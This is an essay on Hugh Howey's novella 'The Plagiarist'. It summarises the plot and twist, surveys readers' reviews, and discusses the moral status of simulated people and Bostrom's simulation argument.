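# Hugh Howey's "The Plagiarist" and the ethics of simulated conscious beings

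## What happens in "The Plagiarist"?

"The Plagiarist" is a 2011 science fiction novella about a literature professor who visits computer-simulated worlds, memorizes books written by their inhabitants, and publishes them at home. Its author, Hugh Howey, is an American novelist who worked on boats, as a roofer and in a bookstore before writing full time, according to Locus' profile *Hugh Howey*. He is best known for *Wool*, a story about people trapped underground after a catastrophe, which came out later that year and grew into the Silo series.

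Howey self-published the novella on 24 February 2011, according to Goodreads' *The Plagiarist* page and a bookseller's listing, SureShot Books' *The Plagiarist*, though the blog post Sooz Book Reviews' *The Plagiarist by Hugh Howey (Science Fiction Sunday no 3)* (2013) gives 15 March. The paperback has 64 pages. In *Wool*, a post on his website, Howey introduced the story of that name as another short novella of about the same size, 10,000 to 15,000 words, which a reader could finish in one sitting. The magazine *Lightspeed* reprinted "The Plagiarist" for ebook readers in May 2016, as its editor John Joseph Adams announced in *Editorial, May 2016*. Howey also included it in his 2017 story collection *Machine Learning*, where he wrote an afterword for every story.

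A simulated world is an environment run on a computer, with inhabitants who act and create things that nobody scripted for them. A shopkeeper in an ordinary video game speaks lines that a writer composed in advance, but a shopkeeper in a simulated world might write a novel that surprises the programmers. Such an inhabitant is a simulated person, someone whose mind, if there is one, comes out of the computation. Clever behaviour does not prove that there is a mind. Consciousness means having experiences, such as the pain a person feels from a burnt hand. A smoke alarm presumably feels nothing. Moral status means mattering morally for one's own sake. A dog has moral status, so kicking it wrongs the dog itself, whereas smashing a vase can wrong only the vase's owner. Early on, the story raises the question of whether Adam's simulated authors have moral status, and it leaves that question open.

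The plot turns on a surprise, and the account below gives it away.

### Adam's two lives

Adam Griffey teaches literature at a university. He has always wanted to be a writer, but his problem is that he was "too good at reading", a line two Goodreads readers quote. He compares himself with great writers and gets little done. Kat Hooper's Fantasy Literature review, *The Plagiarist by Hugh Howey*, gives the fullest account of the first half of the story. It explains that Adam's university has a new technology for visiting simulated worlds. He searches them for brilliant authors, memorises their work and brings it back to sell, which has made him famous.

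Adam has to memorise whatever he takes from a simulated world, because visitors cannot copy files or carry books out. His ability to do this makes him valuable. Jana Nyman, reviewing the later collection in Fantasy Literature's *Machine Learning by Hugh Howey*, credits him with a photographic memory and describes him sitting in a university computer lab with his head wired to a machine.

Reviewers differ on whose name goes on the books. Some say Adam passes them off as his own. Travis, a Goodreads reviewer, expected this and thought the title misleading when it didn't happen. He quotes Adam telling his mother "I discovered the book" and pointing her to the copyright notice. Hooper agrees that Adam gets credit for finding the talent, plus the money from sales. This version is safer because Travis quotes the dialogue. It also makes the arrangement odder than ordinary plagiarism, which depends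 on concealment, because everyone in Adam's world knows where the books come from. Hooper says the excuse is that the author lives in another world, so the copying doesn't count.

Literature is a small part of what people take from the simulations. Suncerae writes on Goodreads that server farms support an almost limitless number of simulated worlds, whose inhabitants are self-aware. Researchers set teams of simulated scientists to look for cancer cures, or start new worlds to study how planets form. Whole civilisations rise and fall while people outside collect the results. Adam collects novels, and his colleagues in other departments do the same with science, technology and art. According to Hooper, every field is advancing rapidly.

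The inhabitants know none of this. Nataliya, another Goodreads reviewer, notes that the authors Adam copies have no idea that they are not "technically" real. They cannot object to the copying or ask for a share.

### Belatrix, Amanda and the servers

The newest world Adam visits is called Hammond, according to Sooz Book Reviews. There he falls in love with a simulated woman, Belatrix (some reviewers write Bellatrix). He stops searching for books and spends his visits with her. Outside the simulation, his teaching suffers, and according to Nyman he neglects the housework and his own body. The novella describes him as "faking his real life so he can live his fake one," a line readers have saved on Goodreads' *The Plagiarist Quotes* page.

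Adam also has an online girlfriend, Amanda, who wants to meet him in person. He feels some shame about Belatrix and neglects Amanda, but she is persistent, including about his poetry.

Adam can't finish a novel, but he writes haiku, and one opens each chapter. According to Sooz Book Reviews, the poems come to him naturally and he keeps them in his head, though Amanda occasionally persuades him to share one. Nyman, who thought the haiku quite good, says Adam writes them only for his own enjoyment. For most of the story they seem to be just characterisation, showing that a man who lives off other people's masterpieces also does modest original work.

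The servers then reach their limit because, as Suncerae explains on Goodreads, the simulated worlds have started to build simulated worlds of their own. A computer inside a simulated world is itself only a pattern in the machine outside, so any world it runs uses the same hardware, and a civilisation that becomes good at simulation needs more of it. The operators choose some worlds for deletion. Adam's university announces that it will wipe Belatrix's world because it takes up too much space, and Hooper's summary stops with Adam on "a mad scramble" to save the relationship.

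Visitors can take nothing out of Hammond except what they remember, so losing Hammond means losing Belatrix and every book that nobody has memorized.

### The ending

Adam's own world turns out to be simulated as well. The most detailed account of the ending comes from Timothy Ward, an author who reviewed the novella on Goodreads in May 2012. Ward describes reading in "a sense of hoping against hope" that Belatrix's world might escape deletion, then that Adam might at least find closure with her before it was deleted, and then that he might see that Amanda could make him happy. Ward then reveals that Adam "wasn't real", which makes him a simulated person like Belatrix, but does not describe the scene in which Adam finds out.

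Amanda tells Adam that he is a legendary writer of haiku, and Ward found this believable because of the poems themselves. Adam gives one last haiku near the end. Amanda also has a reason all along for pressing him. Nyman found her pushiness annoying until Howey explained it, and then found that the explanation illuminated the whole story.

Neither reviewer spells out the reason or says where Amanda comes from, but the most likely reading is that she is doing to Adam what he does to the writers he visits. She would then belong to the world whose computers run his, and would have come for his poems. The best evidence is his fame. He keeps his haiku in his head and writes them for no one, so he could hardly be a legend in his own world. If he is a legend, somebody carried the poems elsewhere, and Amanda is the person who kept getting him to share them. Ward also calls the story cyclical, and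 saw early on that it had to end where it began. Adam has to memorize whole novels page by page, and if the same rule applies to visitors to his world, a seventeen-syllable haiku is about the easiest piece of literature to take home.

What becomes of Adam afterwards is less certain. Ward's final hope was that he would "find a way to live on", and it stands at the end of a list of hopes that the plot keeps defeating. Another Goodreads reader called the closing image "perfectly tragic". It seems likely, then, that his world faces the same fate as Belatrix's. One of the chapter haiku, which Nataliya quotes, would do for either of them:

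> It may be erased,
> all that is written. Destroyed,
> all that's created.

Howey leaves clues well before this. A character remarks that about thirty percent of what people see is hallucination, which the brain adds to make the world look less pixelated. On a first reading, this sounds like popular neuroscience. Another haiku, quoted on Goodreads, describes ones and zeros falling like snow and covering the speaker's eyes. It seems to be about logging in to a simulated world, but could just as easily be about living in one. A reader named Jeff began to wonder around page 35 why there was so much description, but decided by the end that it had been necessary.

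The largest clue is the premise. Ward guessed the truth during the backstory about how the plagiarists got started, and it is easy to see why. Once the reader knows that simulated people build simulated worlds and have no idea of their own position, Adam's confidence that he stands outside all of them has nothing much behind it. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument starts from a similar thought.)

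### Reception

Readers have mostly liked *The Plagiarist*. On Goodreads, it has more than 4,000 ratings, 73 percent of them four or five stars out of five. Its average on LibraryThing, from a much smaller group, is 3.86. Boing Boing's short *eBook Review* praised its mix of moral quandaries, love life and poor mental health.

Hooper thought that Philip K. Dick, given another two decades of life, would have come up with this story himself, a compliment that later reviewers repeat. Dick, who died in 1982, wrote novels in which people discover that their world or their own identity is fake. Nyman agreed with Hooper and thought Howey would be pleased, since he acknowledges his debt to Dick throughout *Machine Learning*. The story independently reminded Sooz Book Reviews of *Blade Runner*, the film of a Dick novel about androids, but the reviewer declined to say why because that would spoil the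 plot.

Readers were split on whether the twist was surprising. Sooz Book Reviews did not see it coming, and neither did several Goodreads reviewers, one of whom compared the story to an episode of *The Twilight Zone*. But at least six others there guessed it early, and a LibraryThing reviewer called the ending obvious and the idea unoriginal. Nataliya, on Goodreads, found the story more suspenseful because she knew what was coming. Brian, also on Goodreads, was at first irritated that Adam could not see what the reader could, but later decided that this added a layer to the story. Brian's second view seems right, because Adam spends his working life among people who do not suspect they are simulated, and he never thinks to ask whether he is too.

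Other complaints about the memory rule are more technical. "That isn't how virtual reality works," objected Jesse Kona, who counted the rule among the arbitrary limits that writers like to set between virtual and actual worlds. Tania could not understand why nobody just copied the books. These objections are fair, because a novel in a simulated world is already data on a server, and even if its text were hard to locate, the equipment that shows Adam the page could record the page. The rule makes more sense as a plot device. It gives Adam a job that takes talent, and it gives Amanda a reason to be patient with a man who parts with one short poem at a time.

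Other readers thought the novella was more about writing and publishing than about computers. In lines quoted on Goodreads, Howey describes a popular craze for becoming "great overnight" and a bar not so much raised as "buried under the pile of crap." Sooz Book Reviews compared the simulated worlds to a book market saturated with weak work, much of it self-published, and wondered whether a cull was the answer. That question is uncomfortable because the cull in the story eliminates the writers along with their work.

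### The two blurbs

The publisher's description of *The Plagiarist* exists in two versions, and only the longer one says that Adam's world is real, a claim the ending overturns. In the back-cover text, which LibraryThing reproduces, Adam brings the books back to "his world, the real world, and he sells it." Howey's own web page has the same sentence but stops at "his world". Hooper's review and the SureShot Books listing carry the longer text, and Goodreads has the shorter.

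The longer version is false as a statement of fact, since Adam's world is no more real than the ones he robs. The shorter version avoids that error but still needs explaining. Both versions contrast the people in the simulated worlds with "flesh and blood", and both end with a question about "a living thing", Adam, whose beloved is not supposed to exist. Adam also runs on a computer, so if that makes Belatrix non-existent, he doesn't exist either, and if he counts as alive anyway, so does she.

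## Can the simulated people in the story be wronged?

Readers report two versions of the excuse Adam and his colleagues have for what they take. In Sonja Arlow's Goodreads review, the excuse is that it is "not stealing if the people who created it do not really exist". In Hooper's review, it is that the author lives in another world. Living elsewhere is a poor defence. Nineteenth-century American publishers reprinted Dickens without paying him, because American law gave foreign authors no copyright, and he still had a legitimate complaint. Non-existence would be a good defence if it were true, because someone who doesn't exist can't be robbed.

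But something on the servers writes the novels. The excuse has to mean that the simulated authors exist in some sense but have no minds, or none that count. Most of what readers report about the novella goes against that. The inhabitants include self-aware scientists and novelists, and Adam prefers the company of one inhabitant, Belatrix, to that of anyone in his own world.

The evidence about Hammond is nearly all evidence of sapience, the capacities that go with higher intelligence, such as self-awareness and responding to reasons. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, distinguishes sapience from sentience, the capacity for conscious experience, though the two usually occur together. We infer that other humans have experiences from their behaviour and from knowing that their brains are like ours. An artificial mind might behave the same way but be built quite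 differently, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky leave open whether a sapient being could have no experiences at all. Adam therefore has excellent evidence that Belatrix is intelligent, but weaker evidence that she feels anything. As far as readers report, nobody in the story has a test for whether she does.

### Four different wrongs

Adam's society takes simulated people's work, lets a visitor deceive one of them about what she is, creates them because they are useful, and deletes them when space runs short. A person could object to any one of these practices without objecting to the rest.

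The theft is the mildest of the possible wrongs. An author in Hammond whose novel Adam memorises keeps her manuscript and her readers, but she gets no say in the matter and no share of the money, and she never finds out. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers holds that something can harm a person who never learns of it. Following Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that supplies any experiences its user wants, he thinks two beings with the same experiences can differ in how well their lives go, for instance because one of them is deceived. If an author wants credit for her books, Adam frustrates that desire whether or not she notices. If she has no experiences, most of her complaint no longer applies. Adam isn't deceiving his customers either, so that would leave only the novelists of his own world with a grievance, because they have to compete with the best work of countless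 other worlds.

Deceiving Belatrix is more personal. She thinks Adam is from her own world, but he is a visitor who knows that a university can switch that world off. Unless he tells her, she is choosing a partner without the facts she would most want to have. If she has no experiences, Adam has deceived nobody else, though he may have deceived himself. One could still think less of him, because being comfortable lying to what he believes is the woman he loves is a character flaw whether or not she is conscious. If Amanda is a visitor to Adam's world, as seems likely, she deceives him in much the same way.

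It isn't obviously wrong to create people partly because they will be useful. Farmers have long had children partly for the help, and the simulated scientists who find a cure for cancer presumably get to use it too. Creators go wrong when they think that having made someone entitles them to do as they like with him. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, call this the objection from existential debt. They imagine a robot with a human-grade mind that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After two years, its owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. The robot protests, and the owner replies that it owes him its life and should be grateful for the time it had.

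People sometimes defend humanely raised beef in this way, arguing that the steer would never have lived if the rancher hadn't planned to kill it. Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure about the steer, but they reject the argument for the robot by comparing it with a child. In their example, Ana and Vijay have a son who lives happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday they decide they would rather have a boat, so they kill him painlessly. They wouldn't have had him if they had known they must support him to eighteen, but that doesn't excuse killing him. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that creators owe more to the minds they make than to strangers. One model for this duty is parenthood. They suggest that someone running a simulated world has the duty of a god, because the operator can cause disasters, raise the dead and rewrite the past. Bostrom's *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial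 Minds* (2001) likewise requires creators to make fair provision for the beings they create.

A creator might try to escape these duties by designing people who don't object to their treatment. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), worry particularly about minds designed to want to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their creators. A simulated scientist who wanted nothing except to work for the university would have no complaints, but only because the university had designed the scientist that way. If the scientists have no experiences, however, they are merely instruments, and the university can use them as it pleases.

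Deletion is the most serious of the four. It ends every life in Hammond at once, along with the lives in any worlds that Hammond itself runs, and the university's reason is close to the one about the magazine. Deletion may well be painless, but the case of Ana and Vijay's son shows that this doesn't make it much better. A backup would help, since Schwitzgebel and Garza allow that a death is less of a tragedy when near-identical copies survive. If the university later restarted a saved copy of Hammond, the inhabitants would have lost little more than time. But Adam's scramble suggests that there is no backup.

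Philosophers disagree about whether deleting the inhabitants could wrong them if they can't suffer. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks that a being that can neither suffer nor enjoy anything has no interests to consider. Chalmers, in *Reality+* (2022), disagrees. He imagines "philosophical Vulcans", who see, think and pursue goals such as advancing science but never feel good or bad. He argues that it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. This seems right to me for any being with plans for next week, though the dispute may not matter much for Belatrix, because if she experiences anything, she presumably has feelings about it.

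If nobody in Hammond experiences anything, deleting it is more like burning a library than killing people. Adam's world loses books and discoveries, and Adam loses what he loved. But Chalmers isn't sure that beings without experiences don't matter morally. He uses "zombie" for a being as close as possible to a human but with no experiences. When he polled people about a runaway trolley, most would rather hit five zombies than one conscious human. They were divided when the choice was between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies, which is roughly what Hammond would be if its inhabitants feel nothing. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers writes that in practice he would kill the chicken, partly because intelligence and agency might matter morally even without experience.

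### The ending as an argument from symmetry

Nyman wondered whether the theft is less serious if the authors are virtual while Adam is real. The ending removes the contrast on which her question depends, and it suggests an argument:

1. Readers credit Adam with a mind. They pity him and hope that things will go well for him.
2. Adam turns out to be the same kind of thing as Belatrix.
3. This discovery takes away nothing that readers knew about his thoughts and feelings.
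4. So they can't deny Belatrix a mind merely because she is simulated.

Ward's hopes for Adam, which outlasted the revelation, fit the third step. Chalmers argues similarly without referring to the novella. He says it would be unacceptable to kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human, provided that the simulated people are conscious. He invites anyone who finds this unreasonable to suppose that we are simulated. Few people would agree that our simulators were then entitled to kill five of us to save one of themselves, and it is hard to see why being one level further down should make killing us more acceptable.

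One way to resist is to point to a difference between the characters. The narration gives Adam's thoughts, as when he wonders whether a sufficiently boring untruth counts as a lie, but it shows Belatrix only as he sees her. Readers therefore have better evidence about Adam, but only because Howey tells the story from his point of view. If Amanda had narrated it, readers would see Adam as a reserved man with a gift for short poems, and she might have told herself that he wasn't really there.

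The other consistent response is to conclude that Adam never had a mind either. But no story can show that a real simulation could be conscious, because an author can simply stipulate that a character has a mind. A teapot in a fairy tale can be lonely, and no reader concludes that china has feelings. Likewise, if Howey writes that Adam is ashamed, then Adam is ashamed in the story, whatever real computers can or can't do. A reader can therefore weep for both Adam and Belatrix while believing that no real program could be conscious, but it is inconsistent to weep for Adam and dismiss Belatrix for being simulated.

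Fiction is better evidence about what we value once we know who has a mind than about who has one. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that reading widely in science fiction, with its conscious spaceships and simulated people, supports the view that only psychological and social properties matter directly to moral status, whatever kind of body a being has. Whether a computer could have those properties is a separate question that needs other evidence.

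### Could Belatrix have a mind?

Substrate independence is the thesis that a mind can run on any material that carries out the right processes, including silicon. It usually rests on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. A clock can keep time with springs or quartz, and on this view a mind can run on neurons or chips. The argument that Belatrix is conscious needs a stronger claim because, as far as anyone in the story knows, she is only computation on a server. That claim is computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness.

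In one argument for substrate independence, Schwitzgebel and Garza suppose that a surgeon replaces a small part of someone's brain with an artificial part that contributes to her psychology in exactly the same way. She surely keeps her rights, and would still have them after enough replacements to make her wholly artificial. They acknowledge the argument's weak point, the assumption that the replacements preserve her experience. In *Reality+*, Chalmers argues that a perfect simulation of a human brain would have the same sort of consciousness as the original. Even if he is right, his argument might not cover Hammond's inhabitants. Readers don't report how the inhabitants work inside, and programmers short of server space might well simulate something cruder than a brain.

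The moral claim is easier to defend. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle of substrate non-discrimination holds that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of. They compare rejecting this principle to racism, because whether a being is made of silicon or carbon matters no more in itself than skin colour does. Bostrom had already made the comparison in 2001, using the term "carbon-chauvinism". A companion principle applies the same rule to beings with different origins. A human clone would have the same moral status as any other baby, and by the same reasoning, Belatrix wouldn't have a lower status because someone designed her.

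These principles assume that the experience is the same. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that theirs doesn't imply that a digital computer could be conscious. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude only that some possible artificial beings deserve the same consideration as humans. Those beings might be semi-biological creatures grown in a laboratory, so the conclusion may not apply to Belatrix.

The philosopher John Searle is the best-known critic of the idea that running a program could be enough to produce a mind. In his Chinese room thought experiment, which Schwitzgebel and Garza summarise, a man who knows no Chinese receives Chinese characters, looks them up in an enormous table and passes other characters out. People outside think he is fluent, but he understands none of it. Searle concludes that manipulating symbols isn't sufficient for understanding, however intelligent it looks. A novelist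 in Hammond might likewise write wonderful sentences without understanding them. The standard reply is that the man is only one component, and any understanding belongs to the whole system. I find this reply hard to refute, but I'm not sure it's right.

Searle's more general point is that simulating a thing does not produce it. A simulated hurricane gets nobody wet. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* answers that a simulated calculator really adds. When the thing simulated is a computation, the simulation is another instance of it. The disagreement is about whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition, and neither example can settle that. The rain in Hammond makes Belatrix wet, but that doesn't settle it either, because whether the rain feels like anything to her is the point in dispute. Searle's objection is to programs as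 such, so it applies to Belatrix. He didn't think that machines in general were incapable of understanding, and he allowed that future research might succeed by other means.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives a more biological reason for doubt in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He defines biological naturalism as the idea that only living systems, though perhaps not all of them, are conscious. He points out that brains may do things that digital computers can only approximate, such as those involving continuous electromagnetic fields or chemicals that diffuse freely between cells. Some biological functions also need particular materials, so a program can model digestion in detail without digesting anything. If consciousness depends on metabolism in the same way, then Belatrix is not conscious, because the dinners she eats in Hammond are only simulated.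 Seth also warns that people tend to assume that anything with humanlike language has a humanlike inner life. Adam is especially vulnerable to this bias because he picks out simulated people by their prose.

Seth claims only that a conscious artefact might have to be much closer to a living thing than today's computers are, not that he has shown one to be impossible. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on the article, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If so, a machine could have them without being alive. This supports the case for artificial minds in general more than the case for Belatrix, because an ordinary server might still lack those properties. Another reply, which would support her case, is that an inexact copy may be good enough. Brains differ from one another and keep working through fevers and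 hangovers, so Seth's side needs to show that experience requires something a digital approximation leaves out. Nobody has yet shown this or the opposite.

### Deleting a world that might be conscious

The university has to decide about Hammond without knowing who is right. Here is an invented example. A simulated world has a million inhabitants, and its operators think there is a 1% chance that they are conscious. To keep things simple, either all of them are or none of them are, and each counts as much as anyone else if so. The expected toll of deletion is the average number of people it would kill, weighted by probability:

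0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10,000 people

Deletion would actually kill either a million people or nobody. The 10,000 figure measures how seriously to take that risk. Operators who would never knowingly kill 10,000 people to free disk space have a strong reason not to delete the simulation.

The objection to this kind of arithmetic is that it can demand large sacrifices for beings that are very unlikely to be conscious. A one-in-a-billion chance of consciousness across ten trillion inhabitants also gives an expected toll of 10,000, and populations that large are easy to reach in a story where simulated worlds run further worlds. If a large enough population can always make up for a tiny probability, the operators might have to give up hospitals in their own world to keep the servers on. *The Full Rights Dilemma* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) warns that if we treat doubtful cases as persons, we may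 sacrifice real human interests for things that have no interests worth the sacrifice, and if we don't, we may grievously wrong real persons. The probabilities are also largely guesswork, and if the operators had said 0.001% instead of 1%, the expected toll would have been 10.

I think the objection works against a one-in-a-billion chance but not against a 1% chance. Most people would refuse to cross a bridge that had a 1% chance of collapsing under them, and we don't accuse them of giving small probabilities too much weight. It is reasonable to ignore chances below some threshold, even if nobody can say exactly where it is. But experts disagree so deeply about consciousness that it would take a lot of confidence to put a detailed simulation of a human mind below that threshold. Chalmers thinks even a one-in-a-thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens would make it reasonable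 to save a thousand zombies over one chicken.

To avoid such choices, Schwitzgebel and Garza advise against making beings whose moral status is unclear. Adam's university could have followed this advice before anyone lived in Hammond by giving up some novels and some research. Once the servers are full, the university can still buy more or stop creating new worlds. If deletion has a 1% chance of killing a million people, it should do both before it deletes anyone.

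## How does the story compare with the simulation argument?

Readers have connected "The Plagiarist" with the simulation argument. Jamie, a Goodreads reviewer, thinks the story shows how compelling the "simulation hypothesis" can be. In *Why I Write About AI*, Howey lists the novella among his stories about artificial intelligence but doesn't mention the argument. Nyman noticed a debt to Philip K. Dick throughout Howey's collection.

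The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live in a simulated world. The simulation argument has a weaker conclusion. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of these propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilisations like ours reach a "posthuman" stage, at which they have most of the technology that physics allows.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor simulations, which are detailed simulations of the mental history of people like their forebears.
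3. Almost everyone with our kind of experiences lives in a simulation.

If the first two propositions are false, a fair share of civilisations run ancestor simulations, and each could run a huge number. Bostrom estimates that simulating every human mind that has ever lived would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² a second. (Multiplying out his figures gives a total about fifteen times higher, which doesn't affect the argument.) Simulated people would therefore vastly outnumber everyone else. But if either of the first two propositions is true, there may be hardly any simulated people, and we have no reason to think we are among them.

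A person can consistently accept the simulation argument and reject the simulation hypothesis. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, says that people who accept the argument often find it obvious which of its propositions is true, but disagree on which. He gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" and declines to give a figure.

### The formula

Let p be the fraction of civilisations that reach the capacity and run such simulations, N the average number that each of these runs, and H the number of people in each civilisation, simulated or not. For every original civilisation there are on average pN simulated ones. The fraction of people who are simulated is therefore:

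f = pNH / (pNH + H) = pN / (pN + 1)

If one civilisation in a thousand runs a million simulations, pN is 1,000 and 99.9% of people are simulated. If only one in a billion does, pN is 0.001 and 0.1% of people are simulated.

H cancels because the formula assumes that simulated worlds have the same average population as original ones. Ten simulated worlds, each as populous as the original, would make 91% of people simulated, but if each had a thousandth of the original's population, only about 1% would be.

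Bostrom argues that your confidence that you are simulated should match the fraction of people who are. He compares being simulated to carrying a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effect. If 90% of people carry it and you haven't been tested, you should be 90% confident that you do too. He calls this a "bland" principle of indifference because it applies only when you have no information about which group you belong to.

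### Adam's odds

Suppose a base reality, meaning a world that isn't itself simulated, runs 10 simulated worlds, each with the same population as its own. Then 10 out of 11 people are simulated, and Adam might conclude that he is 91% likely to be one of them.

But Adam does know that his own world runs simulations. In this example only base reality does that, so he would be justified in being certain that he lives there.

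In the novella, the inhabitants of simulated worlds run simulated worlds of their own, which makes these nested simulations. An Italian reviewer on LibraryThing describes the plot as a game of Chinese boxes. Suppose base reality runs 10 worlds, each of those runs 10 more, and each of those runs another 10. That makes 1,110 simulated worlds and one base reality. Adam can rule out the thousand worlds at the bottom, which run nothing. He can also rule out the hundred just above them, because the worlds that his society runs have started to run worlds themselves.

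| Worlds Adam might live in | Total | Simulated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any world | 1,111 | 1,110 | 99.9% |
| Worlds that run simulations | 111 | 110 | 99.1% |
| Worlds whose simulations run simulations | 11 | 10 | 90.9% |

So Adam is back at 91%, although this depends on how deep the hierarchy goes. If it stopped after two levels, only base reality would fit what he knows. He can see how far the worlds extend below him but not whether there are any above.

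Philosophers disagree about how much a civilisation learns from running a simulation successfully. Bostrom says that if we ever run ancestor simulations, we'll have strong evidence against the first two propositions and will have to conclude that we are simulated. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, thinks the evidence is equivocal because success counts against our living in a simulation that prevents further simulations, but not against our living in one that permits them. The table fits Harris's point, since each thing Adam learns about his own simulations slightly lowers his odds of being simulated.

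Adam still has much better evidence than we do. We have to extrapolate from the speed of computers and guess what later generations will want to do with them, whereas Adam knows that at least one civilisation gained the ability to simulate people and used it heavily. Some people object that we might belong to an early generation, living before any simulated people exist. Bostrom replies that if everyone guessed this, almost everyone would be wrong. Adam can't make this guess, because simulated people already exist in his time and he is in love with one of them.

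Adam doesn't know whether Belatrix has experiences. The simulation argument assumes substrate independence. If that assumption is false and no simulated person feels anything, then anyone who feels something can conclude that he isn't simulated.

The story fits the argument less closely in other respects. Adam's colleagues build worlds for research, and nothing in readers' accounts suggests that Hammond recreates their own past. Bostrom concentrates on ancestor simulations because it is less clear that the indifference principle covers minds very different from one's own. That limit probably doesn't help Adam much, because the people of Hammond are similar enough to him that he can have a love affair there, and their novels sell in his world. *The Garden of Simulated Delights* (Story, 2023) offers a version of the argument that suits the novella better, since it requires only large numbers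 of humanlike minds. Civilisations might simulate many Earth-like planets to study, for example, how coronaviruses spread.

Computing resources are also much scarcer in the novella. Bostrom's posthumans can run ancestor simulations with a tiny fraction of theirs, but Adam's university is short of disk space.

### The cost of worlds inside worlds

Bostrom expects simulators to save effort wherever the inhabitants won't notice. The simulators can leave out most of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in compressed form and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looks through a microscope. The novella's remark about hallucination and pixels would fit such a world.

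Computers are harder to fake because their users depend on billions of hidden steps and can check the results. A simulation may have to represent computers down to the individual logic element, so a simulated world could need fairly little computing power until its inhabitants build server farms. In the three-level example, base reality sets up 10 worlds and ends up supporting 1,110, including the nested ones.

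Bostrom sees no limit in principle to how many simulations could be nested inside one another, but simulating even one posthuman civilisation might take too much computing power. If so, he says we should expect our simulators to end our world just as we are about to become posthuman. Adam's society makes the same kind of decision when its servers fill up. By this standard, Adam's own world is in more danger than most, because it supports an almost limitless number of others. Deleting it would free far more space than the university gains by deleting Hammond.

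Simulators have alternatives to deletion when they need to save space. Bostrom suggests that they could stop a civilisation from using too much computing power, or end the civilisation without ending the individuals in it. He thinks most civilisations may be "leaf nodes", which are simulated but never run real simulations of their own. If the university had limited Hammond's computers, Hammond's engineers would have faced a puzzling technical problem, which would be frustrating but much better than being deleted.

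A world may also end because it has served its purpose. Story points out that simulators interested in one event would have little reason to keep the simulation running after it was over. The simulated scientists working on a cancer cure could therefore lose their world once they succeed. Adam's world may be at risk too, if it is worth running mainly for his poems and he has just given away the last of them.

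### A ban, and a reason to behave well

Nobody in the novella seems to consider prohibiting simulated worlds. Bostrom discusses a prohibition because it is one way the second proposition could be true. Advanced civilisations might all think it wrong to run ancestor simulations because of the suffering inside them. He questions this because it isn't clear to us now that creating a human race is immoral, and we tend to think it good that ours exists. He adds that moral agreement wouldn't be enough, because nearly every civilisation would also have to stop wealthy individuals from running simulations.

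Posthumans might instead lose interest. They may know so much that simulating their ancestors would teach them nothing, and stimulating the brain's reward centres could give them pleasure with fewer resources. In Adam's world, by contrast, medical researchers and publishers profit from the simulations, so a ban would have powerful opponents. It would also need careful wording, because a law that only prohibited starting new worlds would not help Belatrix, while a law against running any world would kill her.

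Bostrom also suggests a selfish reason for simulators to treat people well. Anyone who might be simulated has to consider that their own simulators could reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds. Even people in base reality can't be sure they are there, so they have the same reason, and knowing this strengthens everyone else's. If whoever runs Adam's world judges it by how it treats the worlds below, the plan to delete Hammond will count heavily against it.

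The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows what the simulators want. Story mentions the advice to live as dramatically as possible, to avoid boring a creator who could kill us with a click. But if the people who run Adam's world care mostly about server space, his university would please them by deleting Hammond as soon as possible. Prudence could be a reason either to delete Hammond or to keep it, so it can't replace the direct moral objection to killing a million people.

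### Would prudent civilisations run simulations at all?

Harris argues that fear of deletion makes the second proposition likely. A civilisation that doesn't know whether it is in base reality takes a serious risk by running conscious simulations. It might exhaust the computers it depends on, or alarm the people above it, who also want to survive. Running only a few worlds isn't safe either, because their inhabitants will probably want to run some too. Civilisations that care about their survival will therefore refrain, so we have much less reason to think that we are simulated.

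Harris argues that a civilisation has reason to avoid running simulations even if it acts alone. This answers the objection that people run terrible risks all the time, as with nuclear weapons and climate change. Harris considers those largely problems of collective action, since a state may have reason to keep its weapons whatever other states do. Harris adds that a civilisation advanced enough to run simulations has probably survived this long by taking such dangers seriously.

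Adam's world is a fictional counterexample. Its people have the technology to simulate worlds, and even when they run short of server space, they don't wonder whether they are being simulated by someone with the same problem. One invented civilisation isn't evidence about real ones, but under the formula, a few exceptions would be enough to make most people simulated. If one civilisation in a million is this careless, and each careless one runs a billion worlds, then pN is 1,000 and 99.9% of people are simulated. Harris could reply that careless civilisations will be deleted before they run a billion worlds. That may be true of simulated ones, but nobody can delete a civilisation in base reality. Harris's argument gives a good reason to lower p, though probably not by enough to establish the second proposition.

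The fear would also lose most of its basis if it stopped almost everyone from running simulations, because almost nobody would then be simulated. Harris credits the philosopher Preston Greene with showing that this dependence makes the expected value of running simulations unstable.

### Can simulated evidence support the argument?

The case for posthuman computing power comes from observing our own world. If our world is simulated, we may learn nothing from those observations about the computers outside it, so the argument seems to undermine its own evidence. Bostrom cites a 2004 manuscript by F. Besnard that makes a version of this objection. Adam's position illustrates the problem, because everything he knows about simulation comes from servers that are themselves simulated on a machine he has never seen.

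Bostrom replies that at least one of the three propositions is true whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are, then simulations must be possible, and the third proposition is true. If we aren't, we can trust our evidence about computers, and the original argument still applies.

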